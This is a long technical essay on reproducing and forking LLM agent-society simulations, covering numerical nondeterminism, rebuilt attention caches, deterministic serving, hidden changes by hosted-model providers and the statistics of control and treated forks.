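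The differences also tend to begin at particular places in a text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, collected 1,000 responses to one prompt from OpenAI's hosted model 4o-mini, all with the same seed. They arranged the responses as a tree, in which responses share a branch until their tokens differ. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and almost all of the others had two. When they repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had only one.

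The 5% and 0.2% figures are not the share of tokens that flip, and they can't serve as a flip rate for the village. Once a response has diverged from all the others, its branch can't split again, so a long ending adds many points that count as stable. A point also counts as a split even if only one of the 1,000 responses departs from the rest. The comparison changes both the model and the machine, and hosted models may vary for reasons that a researcher can't see.

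### One changed word in the village

Assume that each of the six agents makes one call a day, in which it writes a message and decides its catch. From day 81 to day 100 that makes 120 calls. At 125 tokens a call, the village writes 15,000 tokens. Assume also that numerical nondeterminism changes one token in 10,000, independently of the others. The chance that no token changes is then

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

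Even with perfect control of sampling, only about 22% of control forks would match the live run to day 100. By the end of day 90, slightly more than half would already differ from it somewhere.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Cooper and colleagues use the same kind of formula, and in the cases where they saw any divergence, its prediction was typically about 1.5 times the measured figure. One of their models, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems in roughly 300 tokens, and about 6% of pairs of answers differed on a single GPU. That is about two flips per 10,000 tokens, a rate that would leave only 5% of the village's forks unchanged. Across the three GPU types, answers to 71% of the same problems diverged, or about four flips per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, a fork on a different type of GPU would almost certainly diverge from the live run.

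One of these flips happens on day 84, when "four" and "five" are almost tied as Ines announces her catch. She writes "four" in the live run and "five" in the fork. Tomas speaks after her, so his prompt contains her message. In the live run he also settles on four, but in the fork he takes five to keep up with her. The evening program therefore subtracts two more fish in the fork than in the live run, and the smaller stock breeds fewer young. On the morning of day 85, all six agents in the fork see a lower fish count than in the live run.

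After that, the two villages would continue to differ even if all arithmetic, including rounding, were perfectly repeatable. The model now receives different prompts in each village and would answer many of them differently. Ines's larger catch is also in the agents' memories, and an agent may bring it up on day 95.

Many flips would have smaller effects. If Ines writes "big" instead of "large", everyone may still catch the same number of fish, although the word stays in later prompts and could change the outcome of another near-tie. None of the experiments in this section involved a society of agents, so they don't show what share of flips would affect the fish stock.

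### Expert sums and rebuilt caches

Many large models have an extra place where the order of a sum can matter. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and adds their outputs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash selects six experts for each token, and their outputs can be added in 720 orders. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) reports an experiment that froze the model at one token and one layer, then changed only how it added the six outputs.

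One version rounded the total to bfloat16 after every addition. Swapping the first two outputs makes no difference in this version, which leaves 360 distinct orders. Zhu gave the model the opening "A friend called yesterday" in Chinese. In 202 of the 360 cases, the continuation had the friend's company laying people off. In 113 the company was hiring, and the other 45 mentioned neither. Zhu then extended five random layoff cases and five random hiring cases to 64 tokens, and each stayed on its subject.

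These counts don't give the chances of each story on a real server, because the software Zhu used normally keeps the running total in FP32. With an FP32 total, all 192 runs with shuffled orders produced the normal text. Zhu shows that rounding in a single sum can change what a story is about, but not how often this happens in practice.

A companion test with 50 prompts used the order that disturbed the model's internal values most for each prompt. The texts had diverged for 12 prompts after 8 tokens, 24 after 16, and 36 after 32. The internal values can therefore differ for some time before the text does. In another of Zhu's runs, the internal values had already changed while the first four tokens still matched the normal ones, and the text then put the story's sheep in a "pen" instead of a "fold".

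This matters for a checkpoint that leaves out the attention cache, because the rebuilt cache may not be numerically identical to the original. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, measured the effect with a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 difficult science questions. The model stopped partway through each answer, then continued once from the cache it had built token by token and once from a cache rebuilt from the same tokens in a single pass.

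| Out of 200 questions, at temperature zero | bfloat16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations with different text | 166 | 0 |
| Different final answers | 49 | 0 |
| Answers that changed between right and wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Correct answers, original cache | 93 | 92 |
| Correct answers, rebuilt cache | 95 | 92 |

The bfloat16 texts typically diverged 88 tokens after the restart. To test whether the cache was responsible, Lorup swapped the two caches in 24 of the differing cases, and each continuation then followed the cache it had received. The same happened in all 43 differing cases with a later version of the model.

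Two rebuilt caches always led to the same text as each other, and so did two copies of the original cache. Comparing restored copies only with each other would therefore have missed the difference between rebuilt and original caches, just as it missed the misplaced random-number stream in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test. The rebuilt runs were not exact replays, but the number of correct answers barely changed, so the results are compatible with a distributional match on accuracy to within a few percentage points.

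In the village, this problem arises if the server keeps parts of an agent's cache from one day to the next. The live run would start day 81 with the old cache, while a restored fork would build a new one. The researcher can remove this difference by making every run, including the live one, compute each prompt from scratch, although this is somewhat slower.

### What deterministic serving can do

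Engineers can address numerical nondeterminism either by making the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token or by fixing the order in which numbers are added.

Yuan and colleagues took the first approach with LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. Thinking Machines Lab took the second by rewriting the routines to split each sum the same way whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse combines 32-bit calculation with a fixed order of addition that is also the same on different types of GPU.

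| Method | Differences that remained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full FP32 | 2.2% of problems across twelve set-ups | About twice the memory and time of bfloat16 |
| LayerCast | Under 3.4% of problems | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
| Batch-invariant routines | None in 1,000 answers to one prompt | 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test |
| ReproFuse | One problem in one of twelve model-and-benchmark pairs, across three GPU types | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

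The batch-invariant figures come from Thinking Machines Lab's own test. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, and only one text with the batch-invariant routines. The timings appear in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Cooper and colleagues found that cutting rounding errors to a tenth also cuts the number of flips to about a tenth, but no reduction stops them altogether. Fixing the order of arithmetic is the better method for exact replay, but it has to cover every operation. ReproFuse fixes the order only in the model's largest multiplications, and its one remaining difference came from a part it leaves alone, on the H100 GPU. Its answers did not vary on a single GPU.

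Common serving programs now also offer deterministic modes. LMSYS built one for SGLang using routines from Thinking Machines Lab, and vLLM has a batch-invariant mode that is still in beta. Lorup tried the vLLM mode with a model that vLLM's documentation lists as verified. Repeating the same batch gave exactly the same tokens for all ten prompts, but only seven prompts gave the same tokens when run alone as when run in a pair. Ten prompts is a small test, but it's enough to show that researchers should check the mode with their own model and batches.

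Exact replay of the village is therefore realistic if the researcher keeps the same GPU type and software, uses a deterministic mode that has passed such a check, and gives each call its own seed. If that is too slow or too much work, the researcher can aim for a distributional match instead, and run control forks on two serving set-ups to see whether the outcomes differ.

### An exact replay is still one draw

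If the live village collapsed on day 93, a researcher with exact replay can rerun it, stop on day 88, and read a prompt that the original log didn't keep. They can trace the collapse to Ines's message or to a mistake in the evening program, knowing that each replay reproduces the same collapse.

If a run collapsed after day 80, replaying it 100 times will give 100 collapses, whether the chance of a collapse from day 80 was 5% or 95%, because the seed fixes the course of events. Zhu ran each of the ten longer stories twice, and every pair matched token for token. Repeating a hiring story produced the same hiring story, so no number of repeats would have shown that layoffs were the more common result among the orders tested.

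Agreement between set-ups doesn't by itself make an estimate of a model's score more precise. Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7. On AIME'24, with 16 runs per set-up, Qwen2.5-7B had exactly the same average score in all six set-ups with FP32, while its averages in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. They conclude that researchers who use bfloat16 may need many more runs for the same statistical confidence. I don't think this follows. The FP32 averages almost certainly matched because the same seeds produced the same answers in every set-up, so the repeats add no information about how the model would score with other seeds.

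To find out how often the village collapses, a researcher has to keep the live run's temperature and give each control fork a different seed. If the researcher records the seeds and uses deterministic serving, they can also replay any interesting fork. Setting the temperature to zero and letting rounding errors make the forks differ does not measure chance, because rounding mostly decides between tokens that are nearly tied. If the model gives "four" 50% and "five" 30%, a fisher who samples normally will say "five" in about three forks out of ten, but at temperature zero a rounding error will almost never produce it.

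## What can a model provider change without the researcher seeing it?

If the six fishers run on a hosted model, the researcher sends every prompt to a company's servers and gets text back. The researcher can save the prompt, the reply and the settings. Hidden provider-side state is anything on those servers that affects outputs but that the researcher can't see or save. It can change between the live run and a fork even when every file in the checkpoint is intact.

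### What happens to a prompt after it leaves the village

Each request names a model, but the name may not always refer to the same weights. Some names include a date, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview, and a provider normally uses a dated name for only one release. The provider may switch an undated name to a newer version without any change in the researcher's code.

The provider also adds text to the prompt. *Advanced usage*, a guide to OpenAI's API, says that every message uses a few extra tokens for "behind-the-scenes formatting", which may later change slightly. A finished product such as a coding assistant adds much more text, including instructions on how long the answers should be.

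Next, the provider picks a machine and a batch for the request. Both can affect rounding, which can change the model's choice between nearly tied tokens. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a user can request a service tier with its own price and speed, and the reply names the tier actually used, which may differ. A researcher can log the tier, but the reply doesn't include the machine or the batch size.

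A content filter may remove part of the model's answer. Suppose Tomas threatens to sink Ines's boat, and the provider tightens its filter after the live run. Ines reads the threat in the live run but not in the fork. OpenAI marks filtered replies with the stop reason "content_filter", so the researcher can count them but doesn't know which rule the filter applied. A service may also switch to a fallback model when the chosen one is busy or refuses, so it is worth saving the model name from each reply as well as from the request.

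### Changes that should affect only cost

Prompt caching shouldn't change what an agent does. The provider keeps the attention cache for the start of a prompt, so that the next prompt with the same start costs less. OpenAI offers to keep it for up to 24 hours. The model works from the same text with or without the cache, so the only differences are the small rounding differences that Lorup measured. A researcher who needs a distributional match can usually ignore those.

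A faulty cost-saving change can still alter behaviour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes one such change to Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, which gives the model a record of why it took each step. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The cache for these sessions had expired, so their prompts had to be processed again, and shorter prompts would cost less. The program was supposed to delete the reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

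This case is a problem for anyone who forks a society, because a restored checkpoint is an idle session. If the village had run on Claude Code, the live run would have continued from day 80 to day 81 without a pause and kept all its reasoning. A fork started the next morning would have lost the older reasoning. Even if the change had worked as intended, it would have removed that reasoning once. Comparing control forks with one another would not have revealed this fault either.

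Anthropic traced the complaints to two other changes. It had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, and it had added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction lowered the score on one later evaluation by 3%. All three changes were in the products built around the model, and Anthropic says its API was unaffected. A researcher who calls the API directly and writes the whole system prompt bypasses those products.

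### What the checkpoint can hold

| Part of the service | What the researcher can save | What they can't save or check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name in the request and in each reply | The weights, and any revision behind the name |
| Seed | The number sent with each call | Whether the server used it |
| Backend fingerprint | Its value, if the provider returns one | The configuration it stands for |
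| Conversation | The full text, if they resend it with every call | Anything the provider holds only under an identifier |
| Reasoning | Any reasoning text that comes back | Reasoning that stays on the server |
| Instructions and filters | Their own instructions, and the stop reason | The provider's additions and rules |

OpenAI describes its seed setting as a beta feature that makes "a best effort to sample deterministically" but doesn't guarantee it. The reply may also include a fingerprint, which OpenAI (2023) introduced as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. If the fingerprint changes between runs, there is therefore good reason to distrust a comparison of them, but a matching fingerprint is only weak evidence that they are comparable. A 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, which covers OpenAI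 models on Microsoft's servers, warns that replies often vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same, and that longer replies vary more.

OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. It recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, and according to a user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, Responses has no seed setting.

Stored conversations are a bigger problem for a checkpoint. With Google's *Interactions API*, a program can send the identifier of the previous exchange instead of the whole conversation. Google stores exchanges by default, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), a third-party log, paying users can now also choose 7, 14 or 28 days. API Evangelist (2026) describes this as a change from a conversation the user owned and could replay to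 a resource on Google's side.

If the village's checkpoint holds six identifiers and no text, it becomes unusable when the identifiers expire. Retrieving the text later may not work either. A user on Google's forum reported in *Interactions API - Input retrieval* that fetching a stored exchange seemed to return the model's output but not the input.

Even while the identifier is valid, Google does not carry over the system instruction, the tools or settings such as temperature from one exchange to the next, so the program has to send them every time. A fork that restores only the identifier would give the model 80 days of talk without the system instruction that specifies which fisher it is.

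Google still lets users turn storage off and send the full history with each request. A researcher who plans to fork should do this, although it costs more because Google links cheaper caching to its stored conversations.

Interfaces differ in how they handle reasoning text. In OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, the reply includes the number of reasoning tokens but has no field for the reasoning itself, so the researcher can't read why Ines took five fish. They can still build a complete next prompt, because they write it themselves and it wouldn't have included the reasoning. In Claude Code, the reasoning does go into later prompts, so a checkpoint must save it and a fork must send it back.

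### Four repeated calls

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried a seed on a model hosted by a third party, which they called through a proxy at a temperature of 1 during a customer-service benchmark. They repeated three requests byte for byte with the same seed, which gave four pairs of replies to compare, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls and both complete episodes matched exactly.

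Four pairs, from only three requests, are very few, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that the sample is small. A service that reproduced half of its replies would still reproduce none of the four about one time in sixteen. The sample is so small because once a conversation diverges, its later requests differ from the originals. Of the 56 calls made during the reruns, 52 no longer corresponded to an original request.

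The researchers also can't tell whether the seed was used. No reply contained a fingerprint, and the proxy or the server behind it may have dropped the seed without returning an error. At a temperature of 1, two long replies sampled without a seed would almost never match, so ordinary sampling is enough to explain the result.

A researcher could test whether the server ignores the seed by sending the prompt that ends "Tomorrow I will catch" 100 times with the same seed, limiting each reply to one token. If the server uses the seed, nearly all the replies should be the same word. If it doesn't, roughly 50 should be "four", 30 "five" and 20 "six".

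### A giving rate that moved within days

Even a perfect seed would not make a run repeatable if the model's probabilities changed. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, saw behaviour shift in this way when language models chose between keeping one credit and giving it to a partner, who would then receive three. When the agent knew nothing about its partner, the share of decisions to give rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model name stayed the same.

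Wu and Xiao usually collected 24 decisions per condition. If they did so here, the change of 0.33 has a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.55, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But it was picked out from many measurements, and smaller shifts in the same study could easily be noise. For example, chance could account for the spread across three batches that their records attribute to Claude Sonnet 5, in which agents who were told that the study had 200 participants gave in 50%, 71% and 79% of decisions.

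The study doesn't identify the cause of the shift, and the most obvious explanation, a model upgrade, fits it badly. Wu and Xiao reached their main model through the vendor's command-line tool. Their records list Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 July and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13 July, but they did not log which model answered the earliest calls. The agents listed as Sonnet 4.6 gave in all 24 baseline decisions, more often than in any of the reported Sonnet 5 batches, so an upgrade from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 should have lowered the rate of giving.

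Several contrasts between conditions varied less across versions than the rate itself. On each version tested, agents gave less after a report that their current partner had kept a credit, and a report about somebody else made no detectable difference. Wu and Xiao conclude that the direction of a controlled contrast may be more reproducible than an absolute level. Each contrast still has to be checked, because agents on one version responded strongly to evidence given as a percentage and agents on another did not.

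The way a provider runs a model can also matter as much as the weights. Wu and Xiao tested the same weights of DeepSeek's v4-flash with reasoning mode on and off. After a bad report about the partner, the agents gave to the partner in 0 of 24 decisions with reasoning on and in all 24 with it off. Providers sometimes change the default for this setting. Anthropic used a lower default in Claude Code from 4 March to 7 April, and OpenAI's gpt-5.1 defaults to no reasoning, while most earlier OpenAI reasoning models default to a medium amount. Researchers should set the reasoning effort explicitly wherever the interface allows it.

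### An effect of 0.33 from a board that does nothing

Suppose each fisher decides every day whether to give part of the catch to an unlucky neighbour, and the researcher wants to know whether the harbour board makes them more generous. The researcher runs ten control forks on Monday and ten treated forks on Thursday. On Wednesday the provider changes something, and the giving rate rises from 0.60 to 0.93 for reasons unrelated to the board. The estimated effect is

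0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33,

although the board has no effect at all.

Running more forks on the same two days makes the mistaken result look more certain. Ten forks of six agents over twenty simulated days contain 1,200 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.33 plus or minus about 0.03. The ten control forks would also give similar results because they all ran on Monday, so their spread would not reveal the mistake.

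More generally, let *τ* be the true effect, *δ* the change caused by the provider, and *a* and *b* the shares of control and treated forks that run after the change. If the board's effect is the same before and after, the expected difference between the arms is

*τ* + *δ*(*b* − *a*).

In the example *τ* is 0, *δ* is 0.33, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The researcher can't control *δ*, but they can keep *a* and *b* close together.

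Researchers sometimes run the conditions they are comparing under different model identifiers. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) disclose in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* that they did this for two conditions in their DeepSeek runs.

### Interleaving the arms

The simplest remedy is to run the forks in pairs, one control and one treated, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. If the pairs run one after another, a single change by the provider can fall between the two runs of at most one pair. With ten pairs, *b* and *a* then differ by at most 0.1, and the false effect drops from 0.33 to 0.033 or less.

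Interleaving doesn't help when the provider's change alters the effect of the board. If the board lists each fisher's share of the catch as a percentage, one version of the model may respond to it strongly and the next may not. The interleaved result will then be an average of two effects that describes neither version. A ceiling can also change the board's effect, because a board that would raise giving from 0.60 to 0.80 can't add 0.20 to a rate that is already 0.93.

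It also doesn't help with hidden processing that depends on the treatment. The board adds names and accusations to every treated prompt, and a content filter may flag those prompts more often, whatever the date. The researcher would need to compare stop reasons between the arms to notice this.

This scheme does not pair the live run with a fork. If the live run finished before the provider's change, every fork may differ from it because of that change, and a replay certificate will wrongly count those differences as restore errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure the certificate on the provider they use. For the village, the simplest way is to start several control forks before the live run reaches day 100.

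### Repeating control forks on each date

Some experiments can't be interleaved, for instance because the researcher thinks of the harbour board only after seeing Monday's results. The researcher can then run a few new control forks with the board on Thursday. If the new controls give at a rate of 0.93, which differs from Monday's rate, the researcher knows that the model's behaviour has changed and compares Thursday's board only with Thursday's controls.

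This requires more forks, and it can miss a change in the middle of the day. It also can't show what the board would have done on Monday, because nobody ran a treated fork with Monday's model. Pooling the control forks from all dates to get a larger sample would reintroduce the original error.

### Asking the same questions every day

The researcher can send a fixed set of probe questions before and after each batch of runs and compare the answers, which costs much less than a fork. Wu and Xiao's giving decision would work well as a probe. About 22 answers on each date give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 93% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47% with the same reliability takes about 4,400 answers on each date.

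The probes also have to resemble the village's real calls. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests missed all three of its problems. Its staff used different builds, the caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the test questions were too narrow to show a 3% drop. The probes should therefore include full day-80 prompts, restored from the checkpoint the same way as the forks.

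Researchers can use saved logs to find changes that nobody wrote a probe for. InfoQ reports that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms it describes largely match hers.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) recommends saving the output of every model call and reporting how often a replayed call leads to the same action. A low match rate doesn't prove that the provider changed something, because sampling alone produces mismatches. The researcher needs to compare it with the match rate for calls repeated on the original date.

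Researchers can't use probes to correct a result, however good the probes are. If giving on the probe rises by ten points, the researcher still doesn't know how many fish to subtract from the stock on day 100.

### Using a model whose weights are public

A researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can save the weights, serving software and full prompt, so no provider can change them between runs. Of the four remedies, only this one removes hidden provider-side state; the others balance or detect it. Renting the same model from a hosting company brings much of the problem back, because the company chooses the software, machines and filters.

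An open-weights model doesn't show what a closed model would have done. Wu and Xiao found that agents punished a partner with a bad report on five of six models, though only partly on one of the five, and not at all on the sixth. A researcher studying villages of Claude or Gemini agents can use an open model to confirm that the checkpoint and the experiment work, but still has to run the forks on the hosted model, in pairs, and save the date and the returned model name for every call.

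## What does the difference between two forks measure?

Suppose the researcher runs one control fork and one treated fork back to back, on an unchanged model. The village with the harbour board ends day 100 with a stock of 62, and the village without it ends with 55. Part of that difference of 7 may come from the board, and the rest comes from chance, because the two runs sampled different words and weather after day 80. A single pair of forks can't show how much comes from each.

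### The effect at a checkpoint

The usual solution is to define the effect as a difference between two averages. If *s* is the saved state at the end of day 80 and *Y* is the stock on day 100, the effect of the board at that checkpoint is

*τ*(*s*) = E[*Y* | *s*, board] − E[*Y* | *s*, no board].

Each E is the average over all possible continuations from the same saved village between day 81 and day 100. The researcher can't run them all, so they estimate *τ*(*s*) by subtracting the average of some control forks from the average of some treated ones.

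The effect is specific to the forked state, the outcome measured and the day it was measured. Six fishers with a different past might respond differently to the same board, and a board that raises the stock on day 90 may have no effect by day 100. The average can also stay the same when individual villages change a lot. If the board sends half the villages to 80 and the other half to 30, their average is still 55, so the researcher should also compare the spread and the share of villages that collapse.

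The live run is a poor substitute for control forks, especially if its outcome prompted the experiment. Suppose control forks average 55, but the live run ended at 38 through bad luck, which led the researcher to think of adding a board. If the board had no effect, the treated forks would also average 55, and the village would seem to have gained 17 compared with the live run.

### SocioVerse2 and the word "alone"

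In SocioVerse2, the platform by Zhang and colleagues, an intervention consists of a step, *k*, and an operation on the environment at that step. Before step *k*, the branch copies the behaviour of its parent run. From step *k* on, it computes new behaviour:

*b*′ᵢₜ = *b*ᵢₜ for *t* < *k*, and

*b*′ᵢₜ = *f*(*p*ᵢ, *o*′ᵢₜ, *m*′ᵢₜ) for *t* ≥ *k*.

*b*ᵢₜ is what agent *i* did at step *t* of the parent run, *p* is the agent's persona, *o* is what it observes and *m* is its memory. Primed symbols refer to the branch. This is prefix re-execution, and it also refills each agent's memory, which by default holds the agent's last eight actions.

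In one example, the program forks an eight-step run about the spread of opinions after step 4. A treated branch gets a media campaign at step 5 and a control branch gets nothing. Both copy the earlier steps and call the model only for steps 5 to 8. The effect at each step is then

Δₜ = *Y*(*E*′ₜ) − *Y*(*E*ₜ),

where *E*′ is the environment in the treated branch and *E* the environment in the control branch. Zhang and colleagues write that this difference is attributable to the intervention "alone", because both branches have the same population, behaviour function, seed and history.

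The population is the same, and so is the history, provided that the environment's update depends only on the recorded actions, a condition Zhang and colleagues state. A village with random weather would meet this condition only if re-execution also reproduced the weather.

The argument fails when the behaviour function is a language model that samples its words, because such a model, unlike a fixed rule such as "catch 2% of the stock", can return different outputs for the same input. Two of the platform's case studies, a set of classic simulations and a study of segregation in Chicago, ran their models at a temperature of 0.7. In the Chicago study, one model call also produces action probabilities for a group of similar households, and each household then draws its own action. The two branches share these probabilities, but their households can still draw different actions.

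A shared seed would help only if it controlled those draws. Zhang and colleagues use seeds to build the population and, in Chicago, to choose which households start in the wrong place. Neither use holds the model's words constant.

The difference between two forks comes entirely from the intervention if every decision after the fork is deterministic, because an unchanged fork would repeat its parent exactly. When decisions involve chance, the intervention's effect can be measured by comparing averages over many forks, since chance affects both arms equally in the long run. A single pair of runs with random choices does not isolate that effect, although this is the case most people will have in mind when they see two branches side by side on a screen.

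Some of the platform's own results come from repeated runs. In Chicago, Zhang and colleagues removed race from the prompt and ran the simulation with five seeds. An index of Black–White segregation fell by 0.033 in these runs and rose by 0.110 in matched runs with the normal prompt. These were complete reruns, not forks, but readers can still compare the effect with the spread between runs. The three economic forecasting studies rest on one run each (one per region in the study of consumer confidence), which Zhang and colleagues disclose and attribute to cost. One full Chicago run takes about 275,000 model calls, so 50 runs in each of two arms would take 27.5 million.

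Zhang and colleagues also call their paired branches "simulation-internal contrasts" and say that claims about the real world need outside evidence. Running more forks would not remove this limit, because *τ*(*s*) describes only the simulation's six fishers.

### How many forks does the village need?

Assume that final stocks vary between forks with a standard deviation of 10, with or without the board. The difference between one treated and one control fork then has a standard deviation of

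√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1.

If the board did nothing, about 62% of pairs would differ by 7 or more fish in either direction. If the board added 7 fish, the village with the board would still end up with fewer fish in about 31% of pairs.

Averaging over n forks per arm divides the standard error of the difference by √n. With 50 forks per arm, the standard error is 14.1 / √50 = 2. Averages of 62 and 55 would give an estimated effect of 7 with a 95% interval from about 3 to 11, which is good evidence that the board helps from this checkpoint.

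If final stocks have a standard deviation of 10, the researcher needs roughly 16 × 10² / *d*² forks per arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the 5% significance level. That is about 32 forks per arm for an effect of 7 and about 175 for an effect of 3. The researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from control forks, and ten forks give only a rough estimate. If the final stocks of ten control forks have a standard deviation of 10, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 18.

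The sample size is the number of forks. Fifty forks contain 6,000 daily decisions by individual fishers, but the six fishers in a village talk to each other and share one sea. A chance storm or a persuasive remark can change what all six do, so treating their decisions as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### A matched control

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) is the best source for a worked example of control forks on a large scale. Its experiment uses single agents that repair software, not societies, but it addresses the same kind of question by testing what changes if a different model takes over partway through a run.

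The question matters for routers, programs that save money by sending easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one. Developers often test a router on logged runs by looking up what the other model did on the same task and assuming it would have done the same after a switch. This is reasonable for a single question, because both models see the same input. But an agent's actions change what it sees next, so after a switch the other model may face a situation that never came up in its own run.

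Gonuguntla used two models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Both ran at temperature zero, and an agent had at most 50 steps to fix a bug. Each test went as follows:

1. One model worked on the task until it finished or ran out of steps.
2. The program chose two fork points, 30% and 70% of the way through that run.
3. For each fork, it started a fresh container, repeated the recorded commands up to the fork point, and restored the conversation.
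4. In a control fork, the same model carried on. In a switched fork, the other model took over.

The experiment took about 900 runs and produced 359 control forks and 358 switched ones. To check the rebuilt states, Gonuguntla compared the return code of each repeated command, which indicates whether the command succeeded, with the original. Only one of 11,702 codes differed. This is strong evidence that the commands worked the second time, but comparing the files would have been a stronger check, because a command can succeed and still write something different.

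The main measure was the edit distance between the commands after the fork and those in the original run. It is 0 if the two lists are identical and close to 1 if they have almost nothing in common.

| Switch | Fork point | Control forks | Switched forks | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.674 | 0.941 | 0.267 (0.190 to 0.349) |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.489 | 0.752 | 0.254 (0.189 to 0.317) |
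| Large to small | 30% | 0.232 | 0.895 | 0.663 (0.580 to 0.744) |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.158 | 0.611 | 0.453 (0.374 to 0.534) |

In the first row, commands differed by 0.941 after the switch to the larger model. In the control forks, where the small model continued from its own past, they differed by 0.674, so the switch added 0.267. Without the control forks, a researcher would attribute the full 0.941 to the larger model.

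The table still can't show which switch matters more. The distance can't exceed 1, so a control value of 0.674 leaves room for an increase of only 0.326. The early switch to the large model produced 82% of its maximum possible increase, and the early switch to the small model produced 86%, so the two are nearly equal by that measure. Gonuguntla also notes that the ceiling makes the effect in the first row look too small.

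The next command is easier to interpret. After an early switch to the large model, it differed from the original in 73.9% of forks, compared with 35.2% of controls. After an early switch to the small model, it differed in 76.7% of forks, compared with 5.6% of controls. Much of the change therefore happened immediately, before small differences could build up.

### Two set-ups at temperature zero

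The control forks also show that a single pair is unreliable even at temperature zero. At least one command changed in 90% to 96% of the small model's control forks and in 50% to 53% of the large model's. Gonuguntla calls the large model's forks near-identical to their originals. The distances were small, but this description overstates the similarity because about half of the forks diverged.

The small model ran only in FP8 and the large one only in AWQ, two different compressed formats. Gonuguntla concludes that determinism depends on the set-up and points to the way the server handles FP8 in batches. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the difference could also come from the models themselves. A small model may more often give two commands nearly equal probability, which would give rounding errors more chances to change the output. Running the same model in both formats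 would show whether the format makes the difference.

Under either explanation, chance variation in the village has to be measured on the exact model and server the experiment uses, because a figure from another set-up may be several times too low.

### When the actions change but the outcome doesn't

The switches changed most of the agents' commands but very few results. Under these tight limits, both models solved between 0% and 3% of the tasks in the original runs. Five switched forks had a different result from the original. Three fixed a bug that the small model had failed to fix, and two failed to fix the only bug that the large model had fixed. None of the 359 control forks had a different result.

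That is suggestive but weak evidence. If a result were equally likely to change in either arm, all five changes would occur in the switched arm about one time in 32. The five changes come from only three tasks, and counting each task once raises that chance to one in eight.

Gonuguntla then tested the shortcut that routers rely on by predicting each switched fork from the new model's own logged run on the same task. In the village, this would be like predicting days 81 to 100 under a new model by copying those days from another village that had used the new model since day 1.

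The predictions made from the logs matched the actual result in 97% to 100% of cases, but nearly every run failed, so predicting failure every time would have done about as well. In five cases, the real fork either succeeded or was predicted to succeed, and the predictions were wrong in all five. Three were successes predicted as failures, and two were failures predicted as successes. Always predicting failure would have been right in the last two.

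The logs did no better at predicting the code an agent would submit. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the predicted and actual code had an average similarity between 0.00 and 0.11. Even when the model stayed the same, the similarity between its original code and the code from its control fork was only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one. Five decisive cases are too few to show how often logs mislead in general. The poor match in the code is broader evidence, and it is consistent with the early divergence in the commands.

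Gonuguntla's design runs one control and one switched fork from each fork point and averages over about 90 fork points in each row of the table, which a study of a single village can't do. The average is useful for estimating what a switch usually does, but it gives little information about the effect at any one fork point. To measure that, a researcher would need many forks from the same state.

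### Giving both forks the same luck

Running more forks is the simple way to reduce noise. Simulation researchers also use a cheaper one, called common random numbers, in which the treated and control runs share their random draws. For paired runs,

Var(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) = Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀),

where *Y*₁ is the outcome with the board, *Y*₀ the outcome without it, and the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. If both villages get the same storms, a bad year lowers both stocks and partly cancels out of the difference. With a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two stocks, five pairs give the same standard error of 2 that otherwise takes 50. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes 25 pairs.

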